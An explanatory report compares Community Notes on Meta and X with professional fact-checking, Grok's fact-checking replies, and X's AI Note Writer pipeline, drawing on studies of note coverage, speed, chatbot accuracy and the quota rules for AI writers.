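This greatly affects the number of labels. Mündges, who coordinates the European network of fact-checking organisations and so has a stake in the comparison, compares Meta's 50,000 US notes with the 49.3 million pieces of content that carried a fact-checking label in the European Union in 2025, or about 135,000 a day. The EU figure counts every labelled copy, so it is a poor guide to how many separate claims the professionals examined. Meta also adds an existing note to identical or nearly identical posts in the same app if enough contributors agree, so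 not every copy needs a new note. The extra vote guards against irrelevant matches but takes time.

Meta, by contrast, says that notes now label twice as many US posts on a given day as its old fact-checking programme did (Mantzarlis, 2026, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*). This is hard to reconcile with the European total unless Meta's count leaves out the copies that its software labelled.

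Even if Meta is right about volume, the volunteers check different claims from professional fact-checkers. Mantzarlis looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme is much newer than X's and needs time. Overlap with AFP doesn't fully measure coverage, because volunteers may be correcting claims that AFP ignored. But the volunteers could have used the evidence AFP had already published for these corrections.

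Unlike a note, a fact-checker's false rating can lead Meta to show a post to fewer people, stop recommending it and reject it for advertising. But volunteers may write notes on politicians' statements and opinions, which Meta barred its fact-checkers from rating. Mantzarlis found notes on politicians' posts before the midterms, though relatively few.

The evidence on trust is mixed. Drolsbach and colleagues found that notes raise trust more than flags without explanations do, across the political spectrum, but a professional's explanation of the same length might have raised it just as much. Truong and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people considered lay volunteers less legitimate moderators than experts.

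Volunteers also use professional fact-checkers' work. Borenstein and colleagues classified the links in 664,000 English-language notes, using a list of fact-checking sites, a search for words like "fact-check" in the address and, for the remaining sites, the language model GPT-4. At least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes that raters found helpful and 1% among those they rejected. An earlier study had found 1.2% overall, possibly because it used a shorter list of organisations and counted newspapers' fact-checking desks as news.

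Volunteers' notes linked to fact-checkers most often on topics that a volunteer would struggle to research alone, such as health, science and scams. Notes on posts tied to a broader narrative or conspiracy theory were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. By contrast, a note on a misleading photograph often needs only a link to the original.

Borenstein and colleagues found that 7% of helpful notes link to a professional fact-check, which supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that successful community moderation "heavily relies on professional fact-checking". Their count misses notes whose writers read a fact-check and then cited its sources, so more than 7% depend on fact-checkers, but nobody knows how many more. Helpful notes link to fact-checks more often than other notes do, which may be partly because professionals tend to choose claims that the evidence can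 settle. Still, volunteers would find it harder to rebut the most elaborate false claims if fact-checkers closed. Meta has reportedly renewed its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026, but with less money.

### Corrections that one side will not endorse

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, a claim spread on X that an update of 24,000 late ballots contained no votes for Spencer Pratt, the main conservative candidate. DiResta traces the rumour to an influencer's screenshots of the Associated Press website, taken while the site was updating the California counts. Elon Musk helped spread the allegations. The state's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed them, and fact-checkers soon published the explanation.

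Contributors and AI accounts also proposed corrections. DiResta's earlier article, *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, reports that none of the fifty notes debunking the claim appeared, because raters could not agree on verifiable facts. The number of notes may have made this worse by dividing the available ratings among them. LAist, a local news organisation, reported that influencers had made fraud claims in posts sponsored by the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket.

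In a second case from DiResta's work, a rumour spread in October 2026 that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was in a mental institution. FactCheck.org reported in *Talarico's Campaign-Trail Absence Sparks False Rumor* (2026) that an Ohio mental health centre had denied treating him and that Talarico said he had been at home with flu. DiResta's own AI note writer submitted a correction. Unlike a vote count, this rebuttal depends partly on the candidate's word, which a sceptical rater has some reason to discount. The centre's denial is harder to dismiss, because the centre had no obvious interest in the race.

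Wider samples suggest that the Los Angeles result was not an outlier. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a study of X posts that made false claims about the midterms. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, found that 93.1% of the posts had no note and only 13 had one, which implies a sample of about 190. Indicator found that, around the 2024 presidential election, the posts with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and fairly uncontroversial. Hundreds of checkable claims in X's own "Election Integrity Community" had none. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, told the Oversight Board that roughly half of the notes in research it had seen were on soft news such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes on politically charged events often stayed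 hidden.

These patterns match Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's conclusion that the algorithm under-moderates polarising content. But political corrections can still pass, at least when the claim doesn't divide the raters too sharply. Mantzarlis used a language model to sort the notes he collected from Meta, checked a sample by hand and counted 1,669 about US politics, a quarter of the total.

### Is the consensus requirement worth its cost?

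One defence of the requirement, summarised by the Oversight Board, is that a high threshold puts quality and perceived legitimacy ahead of volume and makes it harder for one group to take control. Low publication rates may then show that the filter is working, as it did with the draft that misdated the Boston footage. Despite the failure in Los Angeles, DiResta has supported the idea since 2022 because a correction from a varied crowd may reach people who dismiss officials and journalists.

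Mündges replies that the requirement gives partisans a veto over accurate notes. Los Angeles fits this description, since correct notes with public evidence stayed hidden there, just as the mistaken Boston draft did. Agreement across the divide may be good evidence for a note, but its absence is much weaker evidence against one, because some raters would have rejected any correction of that claim. The rule is therefore better at selecting notes to show than notes to hide.

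A stronger argument is that a correction persuades few people if one side rejects it. But many readers are undecided, and a note can be useful without convincing everyone. In Twitter's 2021 survey, the average note made people less likely to agree with the post's claim, counting both notes the bridging algorithm would have chosen and notes it wouldn't have. An unapproved note can therefore still inform people. It is harder to measure how much trust the whole system might lose if it regularly displayed notes that one side considered biased.

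The European Fact-Checking Standards Network proposed a compromise to the Board, a "fast lane" in which certified fact-checkers' notes would appear automatically or their votes would carry more weight. This would probably have put a correction on the Los Angeles posts early. It would also return the decision to a profession that many of the intended readers distrust, and it would benefit the network's members.

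### Meta's plans abroad

The case for consensus is weaker in countries divided along more than one line. The Oversight Board warns that groups which disagree about most things may share a prejudice against a minority, so a harmful note about that minority could count as consensus. A group of South Asian organisations gave the Board limited evidence of such majority bias in notes on X in India, which the Board thought plausible enough for Meta to investigate.

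The Board neither endorsed nor opposed expansion, and it did not evaluate how well the US programme works. It found that notes could improve discussion if enough of them appeared, quickly and with protection against manipulation. But it had "serious doubts" that they could deal with harmful misinformation, because notes are delayed and few are published. It advised Meta not to expand to countries in crisis or conflict, those with a history of large disinformation networks or those with persistent obstacles to internet access. It also advised against expanding to repressive countries until Meta could show that contributors' identities were safe. The Board said Meta should give more weight to harms that notes might cause than to harms they might fail to prevent.

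Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, last updated in June 2026, commits the company to implementing the Board's main recommendation "in part". Meta promises to consider the criteria and update the Board, but leaves the format and content of its reports for later discussion.

Three months later, Meta began a test in Latin America that includes Nicaragua and Venezuela, where critics of the government risk prison. This departs from the Board's advice if a test counts as a rollout. Independent fact-checking continues during the test, but people can already enrol, so the risk to their anonymity may begin before any note appears. Meta says it will evaluate each country separately but, as Mündges points out, it has not said what publication rate or delay would be acceptable, or what result would persuade it to keep professional fact-checkers.

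## How well does AI do without people?

Anyone on X who doubts a post can tag Grok in a reply and ask "is this true?", and the chatbot answers publicly without a person reviewing the answer first. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Community Notes also runs on X, so researchers can compare its notes with the bots' answers on the same posts.

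### From a post to a verdict

An automated check starts by identifying the claims in a text. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method, used there to grade chatbots' answers. A model lists every statement that might be verifiable, then keeps those that stand alone, are specific enough to check, make a single assertion and preserve the original meaning. For example, a post saying that a channel "aired old footage to exaggerate today's crowd" makes one claim about the footage's date and another about the channel's motive, and only the first is easy to check.

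The model then searches the web, because most disputed events happened after its training ended. It has to determine which results are about the same event, who published them and whether they were current when the post appeared. Finally, it gives a verdict, which depends partly on how strictly it judges claims. The fact-checkers who set the standard for *NewsBench* marked a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicted it. A rule that was stricter on claims would produce more "false" verdicts from the same evidence.

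With the Boston footage, Grok seems to have failed at weighing sources, since it apparently trusted the unapproved draft note.

Readers often cannot retrace how the AI reached its answer. In *Fact-check? True!*, Wack and Warren (2026) found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

### Grok and notes on the same posts

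Wack and Warren began with a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". They left out queries about posts that had disappeared by August or were themselves replies, which rarely get notes. That left 36,675 queries about 29,294 posts. They matched these with X's public notes data from 1 October, so every post had at least seven months to attract a note.

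No one had written a note of any kind on 84.4% of the posts that people asked Grok about, and only 3.3% displayed one. Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply. When a note appeared, it did so a median of 7.3 hours after the first query to Grok. Only 5.7% of the posts that displayed a note already did so at the time of that query.

The 84.4% overstates the gap, because many of the posts needed no correction. Contributors had written notes on 25.7% of the posts that Grok called false, and 7.0% displayed one. If Grok was right, about 93% of these false posts still had no visible correction.

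The study cannot show whether Grok was right, because it uses Grok's own verdicts to sort posts into accurate and inaccurate. Two people checked a sample of replies, but only to confirm what Grok had answered. The researchers also had a Perplexity model separately judge a sample of 600 queries. Excluding cases it could not settle, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. They note that these figures overstate accuracy wherever both models make the same mistake. The study also covers only posts that someone publicly questioned, so it provides little evidence about falsehoods that nobody doubted.

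Grok's 59-second response time is counted from the user's request, which may come long after the post appeared. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. Requests to verify a post came a median of six hours after it was published, while the first Helpful note took a median of 21 hours. Grok was therefore much faster than the notes, but often too late for people who saw the post early.

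Only 17.8% of the requests in that sample were for verification, while 36.6% were for general information and others were for help with an argument or a joke. Of the 69,157 posts people asked about, 4.9% had any note. Among posts with verification requests, about 10% had a note and 2.2% had a Helpful one. These shares are lower than Wack and Warren's partly because Bobek and colleagues did not exclude replies. After they allowed for a post's popularity and subject, the number of Grok requests about it did not predict whether it would get a Helpful note. Each system seems to have little influence on which posts the other covers.

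AI tools such as Grok may draw people's effort away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected earlier Community Notes trends forward and compared them with the three months after Grok's launch. Note requests, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Participation was already declining for other reasons, and three months of data is a weak basis for projecting a trend, so it is uncertain how much of the fall Grok caused.

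### Posts that turn out to be true

Grok can confirm a post as well as reject it. Among the questioned posts on which it gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% true. Community Notes has no equivalent. Contributors can write and rate notes that classify a post as "not misleading", but X's code gives Helpful status only to notes that call a post potentially misleading.

X stopped assigning statuses to affirming notes in March 2022, after raters often objected that the tweet didn't need a note. Later that year it brought back every status except Helpful, which it says it plans to allow too. Contributors wrote 2,981 affirming notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, more than a quarter of all the notes there, and X displayed none of them.

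This matters when a rumour casts doubt on genuine evidence. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Real footage from the school spread on X, but several posts falsely claimed it came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and how Grok repeatedly cited that work to people who asked. A note could have corrected the false claim, but no note could have appeared under the real footage to confirm that it was genuine.

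Dropping the rule would also be risky. Contributors wrote almost as many affirming notes on posts that Grok classified as false (1,037) as on posts it classified as true (1,046), and raters marked the notes on the false posts helpful slightly more often. If Grok's classifications are roughly right, raters' approval alone is a poor way to decide which affirming notes to display. The bridging algorithm might be better at separating accurate notes from inaccurate ones, but Wack and Warren compared only raw ratings.

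### How often are chatbots wrong?

How well AI does without people depends heavily on the questions it is asked and on who decides what counts as correct. Renault and colleagues compared AI verdicts on real posts with those of professional fact-checkers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions written from same-day BBC reports in six languages. Wilde and colleagues put 3,135 political and news prompts to four models. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots about 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran.

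| Test | Model | Judged against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X, 2025 | Grok-3 | Three professional fact-checkers | 57.9% agreement |
| Same-day news, February 2026 | Grok 4 | BBC articles | 5.0% wrong |
| | GPT-5 | BBC articles | 15.0% wrong |
| News prompts, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | AI judge calibrated on experts | 8.9% of answers contained a false claim |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same | 24.6% |
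| | Claude Opus 4.7 | The same | 41.1% |
| | Grok 4.3 | The same | 42.9% |
| State propaganda, July 2026 | Six chatbots, including Grok | NewsGuard's fact-checks | About a quarter of answers failed to debunk the story |

The first result is close to the fact-checkers' rate of agreement with each other, which was 59.3% when they had to choose between true, false and uncertain. An earlier version of the study, with 100 posts instead of 188, found a wider gap, with 54.5% for Grok and 64.0% among the fact-checkers. In that version, the Grok models that developers can access directly did better than the bot on X, and their results did not differ significantly from the human rate. Grok-3 is now several versions old, so its score is a poor guide to the current bot.

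In the *NewsBench* figures, an answer fails if any of its claims is false, and the average answer contained between 11 and 19 claims. Of the individual claims, 0.85% of GPT-5.5's were false, compared with between 3% and 4.3% of the other models'. These per-claim rates are more relevant to a reply about a single claim, although the disputed claim in a post may well be harder than the background facts around it. The models were weak on elections. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports from the same research that nearly 36% of election answers contained an error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's.

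Some of those errors may be mistakes by the AI judge, which tended to reject claims that experts accepted. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another. The judge ran partly on GPT-5.5, the model that performed best, so it may have missed mistakes that it would have made itself.

NPR's test included only false stories, so it measured how often chatbots miss a falsehood but not how often they reject something true. NPR also counted muddled answers as failures, though Google objected that many of these gave useful context. Even by that count, the chatbots challenged the false stories more often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

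NewsGuard's audits suggest some improvement, though the false claims and some of the chatbots change each time. The average failure rate was 35% in NewsGuard (2025) and just over 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) for January. By August, it was 24% for ten Western chatbots tested only on pro-China claims, according to *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026). Developers have since released successors to every model version in the table, so none of these rates describes the newest systems.

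### Why they go wrong

Most errors in the BBC test came from the search for sources. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), chatbots failed to find relevant material in 38.8% of the wrong answers. In another 32.7%, they relied on a source about the same topic that gave different facts. For example, a BBC Hindi report put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but one chatbot found an English-language industry site and answered 10%. When chatbots found a correct source, they almost always gave the right answer.

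A model can also find useful evidence and fail to use it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) studies this using facts that changed after the models were trained, and records how often a model searches without opening any page. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, answered only 24 of 103 open questions correctly without search, so it needed search to answer most of them.

AI models make more mistakes when a question contains a small distortion. Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in some of their questions, such as who had made a statement. Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70%, and GPT-5's to 19%. Many misleading posts similarly describe a real event with one detail changed. However, the altered questions took the false detail for granted, while someone who asks "is this true?" invites the model to doubt the post.

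AI can also reach a correct verdict through reasoning that differs from a human fact-checker's. In a small check on ten recent false claims, *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 identified most of them as incorrect, but GPT-5's reasoning matched that of human fact-checkers 64.7% of the time and Claude's only 27.8%. Different reasoning isn't necessarily bad, and in the main study a panel of three models accepted most of it. Still, accurate verdicts are weak evidence that the explanations would satisfy a human checker.

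These systems also depend on people to produce the evidence. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. They concluded that even models with reasoning and web search need evidence that someone has selected for them. During the first 40 days of the Iran war, Grok mentioned the fact-checking site Factnameh 560 times, in 17 languages. But chatbots don't always use published fact-checks. When the British charity Full Fact (2026) asked about false claims, several models gave it misinformation, both before and after it had written about those claims.

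### What is missing when nobody judges

A displayed note gives every reader of a post the same correction. Grok's answers are public, but the median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had only 44 views. Two people who ask about the same post can also get opposite answers. Wack and Warren's figures imply that this happened on 233 posts, about 1% of those with a clear verdict. Most of those posts had only one clear verdict, so their answers couldn't conflict. Among posts with more than one, the share was at least 5%.

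Chatbots often disagree with each other. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts both assessed, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues, answers from both bots improved people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's answers when they knew the answers came from Grok. A chatbot may therefore inform the person who asked without giving a verdict that both sides accept.

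AI answers also have no established appeal process like the additional review that X offers for notes. If Grok calls an accurate post false, the person who posted it can argue with Grok in the thread, but people who read its first answer may never see the second. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, the company's search engine stopped generating summaries for them, a response that a broadcaster can get more easily than an ordinary user.

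The third loss is that an error is more likely to be repeated. If human raters misjudge one note, the next may still be judged correctly, because different people with different knowledge rate it. A chatbot applies the same model and search system to every request, so one bad source can produce the same error in thousands of answers, as the Boston draft did on a smaller scale. Asking several chatbots helps only if they don't share the bad source. NewsGuard tested eleven chatbots in two languages and found that they repeated false claims more often in Mandarin than in English, which it attributed to the influence of Chinese state content on Mandarin websites. A shared error is easier to repair, though, because one fix can correct every later answer.

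### When speed and coverage may be enough

These losses may be worth accepting for routine claims. Notes appeared on about 7% of the posts that Grok called false, usually hours after someone had asked about the post. A chatbot that recognised three-quarters of false posts, as in NPR's test, would correct far more of them, and within about a minute of each request. Someone checking whether an old quotation is genuine gains little by waiting for a note that volunteers will probably never write.

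False alarms weaken this argument. Suppose people ask a chatbot about 1,000 posts, half of them true, and it correctly rejects 75% of the false ones, or 375 posts. If we assume it also wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones, or 50 posts, about 12% of its "false" verdicts are wrong. That error rate may be tolerable in a reply to one person, who can ask for sources. It would be much harder to defend in labels shown to every reader, especially when about 97% of the displayed vaccine notes in the JAMA study were accurate.

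The automated check works best when reliable evidence is already online and easy to find, and worst in the first hours of an event, when there may be no reliable source to retrieve. The Los Angeles ballot rumour falls in between. Once fact-checkers had explained it, a chatbot could have passed the explanation on to users who asked, without waiting for raters to agree. But on such a partisan claim, the company that runs the chatbot may have an interest in the answer, and it can change the chatbot's instructions without anyone else's approval.

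## How does X let AI write notes that people judge?

AI models can propose notes through X's AI Note Writer interface, but unlike Grok's replies, these notes reach the public only if contributors approve them. According to Miller and colleagues, developers connect their own programs to the interface, where they can request candidate posts, test, submit and delete notes, and follow the ratings. Raters see purple text on the rating form saying that AI wrote the note, and the bridging algorithm then scores it like any other note.

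Unlike people, AI writers can propose notes only on posts they classify as misleading, as Purnell (2026) points out in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the US think tank R Street.

### The admission test

An operator needs an X account that has a verified email address and phone number and doesn't already belong to a contributor. A new writer's notes collect no ratings until its 50 most recent ones pass three automated checks:

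- At least 95% must have working links, so no more than two of the 50 can fail.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse, which leaves room for one failure.
- A model called ClaimOpinion scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the level that marks off the bottom twentieth.

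The ClaimOpinion check is lenient. The higher mark is defined so that about four-fifths of Helpful notes clear it, while a new writer has to clear it less than a third of the time. The checks don't test whether a note is accurate or whether its links support it, which is left to the raters. Links only have to work, so a neutral note that misdated a video and linked to irrelevant pages could pass.

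Of the 65 accounts that began the test, only five failed, all on ClaimOpinion. Another 13 never submitted the 50 notes, and 15 passed but never published anything. The other 32 published notes for rating, and 19 of those accounts were still active in June 2026.

### Hit rate and quota

After admission, the number of notes a writer may submit each day depends on its hit rate:

> hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) ÷ (Helpful + Not Helpful + Needs More Ratings)

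In a writer's hit rate, a rejected note cancels out an approved one, and a pending note lowers the rate by enlarging the total. New writers can submit 10 notes a day. Once a writer has submitted 20 notes, a hit rate of 5% allows 15 a day, 10% allows 50, 15% allows 200, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

X calculates the rate over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses whichever is higher. The 14-day version leaves out pending notes with fewer than ten ratings, to avoid penalizing writers for choosing posts that few people saw.

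Suppose a writer has submitted 50 notes a day for a month, which makes 700 in the past 14 days. Raters found 90 of the 700 helpful and 15 unhelpful. Of the 595 still pending, X excludes 200 because they have fewer than ten ratings. The hit rate is (90 − 15) ÷ 500, or 15%, and if the last 100 notes did no better, the writer can now submit 200 notes a day. Had X counted all 700 notes, the rate would have been 10.7% and the quota only 71. If raters had rejected ten more of the counted pending notes, the rate would have been 13% and the quota 140.

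A writer's quota also can't exceed five times their recent daily average, except that every writer in good standing gets at least five notes a day. If raters reject three of the writer's last five notes to receive a verdict, the quota drops to five, and if they reject eight of the last ten, it drops to two.

Most people would do badly under these rules. Among human notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, raters find 10.4% helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, so the hit rate (helpful minus unhelpful) is 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would be limited to five notes a day. The best human writers do better. In late 2025, Indicator compared the leading contributors since AI writers had joined. Zesty Walnut Grackle, the AI account behind the Boston draft, had the most Helpful notes, with 174 from 1,143 attempts (15%). The leading human had 105 from 443 (24%).

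The quota rewards AI writers for predicting which notes raters will approve, not for finding the posts that most need correcting. An accurate note that divides raters counts as a miss, so a writer can raise its quota by avoiding contentious subjects. This is awkward for anyone building a bot to check political claims. *What X surfaces to AI Note Writers*, a dashboard for one such bot, estimates that a quarter to a third of the posts X offers are political. It also cites a finding that political posts have 28.4% lower odds of receiving notes than other posts.

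### Four feeds of candidate posts

X sorts candidate posts into four feeds by how strongly users have signalled that a post may mislead. An explicit request for a note counts as a stronger signal than a question to Grok, and X also considers how well each requester's earlier requests turned out.

| Feed | Minimum signal | Posts a day | Median age of posts | Youngest 10% of posts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
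| Small | Several requests | 428 | 10.1 hours | Up to 125 minutes | 24.3% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | Up to 78 minutes | 52.5% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | Up to 52 minutes | 70.3% |
| XXL | One weaker signal | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | Up to 9 minutes | 73.4% |

"Coverage" is the share of posts with a Helpful human-written note that also appear in the feed. It gives a rough idea of how many correctable posts an AI writer could find there.

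A post usually enters the XXL feed first and moves into smaller feeds as signals accumulate. A writer that waits for the Small feed gets a high density of misleading posts, but half of them are already more than ten hours old, and much of their audience has already seen them. The XXL feed offers posts much earlier, but it is 57 times the size of the Small feed and covers only three times as many of the posts that people successfully corrected, so such posts are about nineteen times rarer in it. A writer that drafted notes indiscriminately from the XXL feed would soon lose its quota.

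X makes writers earn access to the larger feeds. Every feed larger than the Small feed requires at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5% and a rejection rate of at most 10%. For the XXL feed, a writer's Helpful notes must also outnumber its rejected ones by at least 100 over the past 90 days. New writers therefore have to build their record on the oldest posts. In June 2026, AI writers other than X's own wrote 95% of their notes on posts from the Small and Large feeds.

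Even the XXL feed leaves out more than a quarter of the posts that people successfully correct. AI writers can't reach those posts through the feeds, while people can write a note on any post they come across.

### One post's path through the Community Writer

Suppose someone shares a three-year-old video of a flood and says it shows today's storm. A few minutes later another user asks Grok whether the claim is true, and the post enters the XXL feed.

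The Community Writer, X's own AI writer, fetches the post and estimates the chance that any note on it would reach Helpful status. The small neural network that does this, the Notable Post Model, uses three kinds of information:

- how people are engaging with the post, including views, replies and reposts
- who wrote it, including the author's followers and history of receiving notes
- the post itself, including its age, language, text and whether it has images or video

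The filter passes only 17.1% of the XXL feed, but that share includes about three-quarters of the feed's posts on which a human note succeeded. It tends to remove posts with too few views to attract ten ratings, even if they are false. The software processes the small feeds and the highest scores first, and within each queue it takes the newest arrivals first.

If the flood video passes, two models research it: Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, a version that X trained further on Community Notes data. Both can search the web and X and examine images and video. CN Grok also receives the sources that users most often suggested when requesting a note. Either model can decline to write a note if the post isn't misleading or the model can't find good enough sources. Otherwise, each writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks each model's best draft.

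Outside developers have a harder time with research. DiResta, who built an AI writer for election rumours, found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. The bot then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish what an election official has already said. To read posts on X, developers would have to pay for access to the posts or to Grok. This is a handicap because Purnell found that AI notes cited X more often than any other source.

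The flood draft next faces three filters, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors:

- The Helpfulness Rejector, another specially trained version of Grok, predicts whether raters would approve the note. It is more permissive when more users have asked for one.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures, and blocks drafts that repeat a recognisable mistake.
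- The Screenshot Rejector examines images of the post and of each linked page. If a note says a video is old, a source must contain exactly the same footage.

The screenshot check addresses mistakes like the one in the Boston draft, whose links didn't support its claim about the date. A draft that fails this check gets one more chance, but must then pass three further checks in a row.

If drafts from both models survive, the Community Writer submits the one from CN Grok. On a random 10% of posts, it may submit the Grok 4.20 draft as well.

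If a submitted note hasn't reached Helpful status after one hour, the models research the post again, and they do so once more after three hours. Another filter, the Revision Rejector, allows a second note only if it differs meaningfully from the original, for example by adding a better source. In June, the software submitted a revision for only 3.8% of the posts on which it had drafted one. If the software processes a post within 45 minutes of publication but leaves it without a note, it looks at the post again 45 minutes later, when more users may have responded.

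A deletion model checks each note's ratings every 60 seconds. It uses the number of each type of rating from people with positive, neutral and negative rater factors, along with the reasons they gave. With three or four ratings, it deletes the note only if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. From five ratings onwards, the confidence threshold is lower. A deleted note still counts in the denominator in X's hit-rate calculation, but a rejected note would also reduce the numerator, so early deletion protects the writer's quota and saves raters time.

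Only writers with access to the XXL feed can see ratings in real time, so a newcomer couldn't run the same deletion model.

### The June 2026 results

From 2 to 29 June, the XXL feed supplied 682,889 posts. The Community Writer drafted notes on 76,787 of them, submitted notes on 8,981 and had a note rated Helpful on 946. DiResta, Mantzarlis and Silverman (2026) point out in *Briefing* that it produced about 240,000 drafts and 3,600 Helpful notes across all feeds and repeat attempts. They add that few outsiders could afford to work on that scale, even though the same rules apply to everyone. The rules also allow an operator to run several accounts. The Community Writer submitted roughly 1,400 notes a day in June, nearly three times the maximum for a single account.

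Miller and colleagues report its share of the whole system, leaving out collaborative notes:

| Measure | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes that reached Helpful status | 52% |
| Views of Helpful notes | 55% |
| Contributors' ratings used | 22% |

The last row matters because ratings are scarce. These shares imply that the Community Writer obtained almost four times as many Helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined. Miller and colleagues also compare it with human "top writers", a status that only 3.5% of active human writers hold. Of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes, 29% went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for top writers' notes.

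Purnell found that AI writers in general had a similar advantage in X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026. AI notes received 304 ratings for each one that became Helpful, compared with 908 for human notes.

Part of this efficiency comes from deletion. An unpopular human note can keep collecting ratings for days, whereas the Community Writer withdraws its own after a few ratings. This does reduce the number of ratings used, but it is little evidence of how well the notes are written. The software also gains efficiency by avoiding posts where no note is likely to succeed.

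Both methods save ratings by giving up early on notes that the bridging algorithm would probably not publish. This is the right outcome for a poor note, but the deletion model is trained to predict a note's status, so removing an accurate correction that one side would have blocked also counts as a correct prediction. With a claim like the Los Angeles ballot rumour, the selection model would probably have picked few of the posts, and the deletion model would probably have withdrawn the notes quickly. The pipeline may therefore add to the shortage of corrections on polarising subjects, though the June evaluation doesn't measure this.

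The Community Writer is also fast. On posts where it and another writer both proposed a note that stayed up, it was first 60% of the time, rising to 95% when the other writer was an AI. Readers benefit from earlier corrections, and contributors who might have written a note often find one already there.

### Do AI notes add to human notes or replace them?

Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) report in *Briefing* that AI writers' share of Helpful notes rose from an average of 11% in December 2025, by Indicator's count, to about 23% in early February. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of Helpful notes. Indicator described AI contributors as replacing the humans who were supposed to make up the community. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product and one of Miller's co-authors, replied that the growing number of AI notes shows that people value them.

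Neither argument shows whether AI notes add to the Helpful notes people write or replace them. AI would write half of all Helpful notes if it doubled the total while people's output stayed the same, but also if it replaced half of theirs.

Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes for X, call AI writing "additive". Part of their evidence is that 42% of posts with a Helpful note had notes only from AI, though some of those posts might have drawn a human note if the AI note hadn't arrived first. Another 30% had no AI-proposed note, which is good evidence that people still cover posts that AI writers miss.

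Their other evidence is that the number of Helpful notes per day grew by 86% between the 28 days to 1 September 2025, just before X admitted the first AI writer, and the 28 days to 20 September 2026. Other changes in that period also affect the figure. In November 2025, X introduced the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings, and by September 2026 the midterm campaign was producing plenty of claims to correct. The starting point was also low. When X announced the interface in July 2025, Indicator reported that the number of notes written had fallen to its lowest level since the programme opened to everyone.

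The number of notes people wrote over the same period is more informative. Purnell counted 59,880 human notes in September 2025 and between roughly 62,000 and 70,000 in each of the next five months, and concluded that AI wasn't displacing human writers. The March total was lower, at 54,433, but the data ended around the 23rd, so the daily rate was still well above September's.

But AI writers still wrote only 7.4% of all notes over the seven months. Miller and colleagues' figures suggest that in June, when the Community Writer alone wrote 41% of notes, everyone else proposed roughly 2,100 a day. People had proposed about 2,000 a day in September 2025 and nearly 2,500 in February. The June figure includes other AI writers, so human output had probably fallen back to about its level before AI, or slightly below.

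People were still proposing notes, but the number that reached the public seems to have fallen further. On the same rough basis, everyone except the Community Writer produced about 120 Helpful notes a day in June, compared with about 170 a day from people alone between September and March in Purnell's data.

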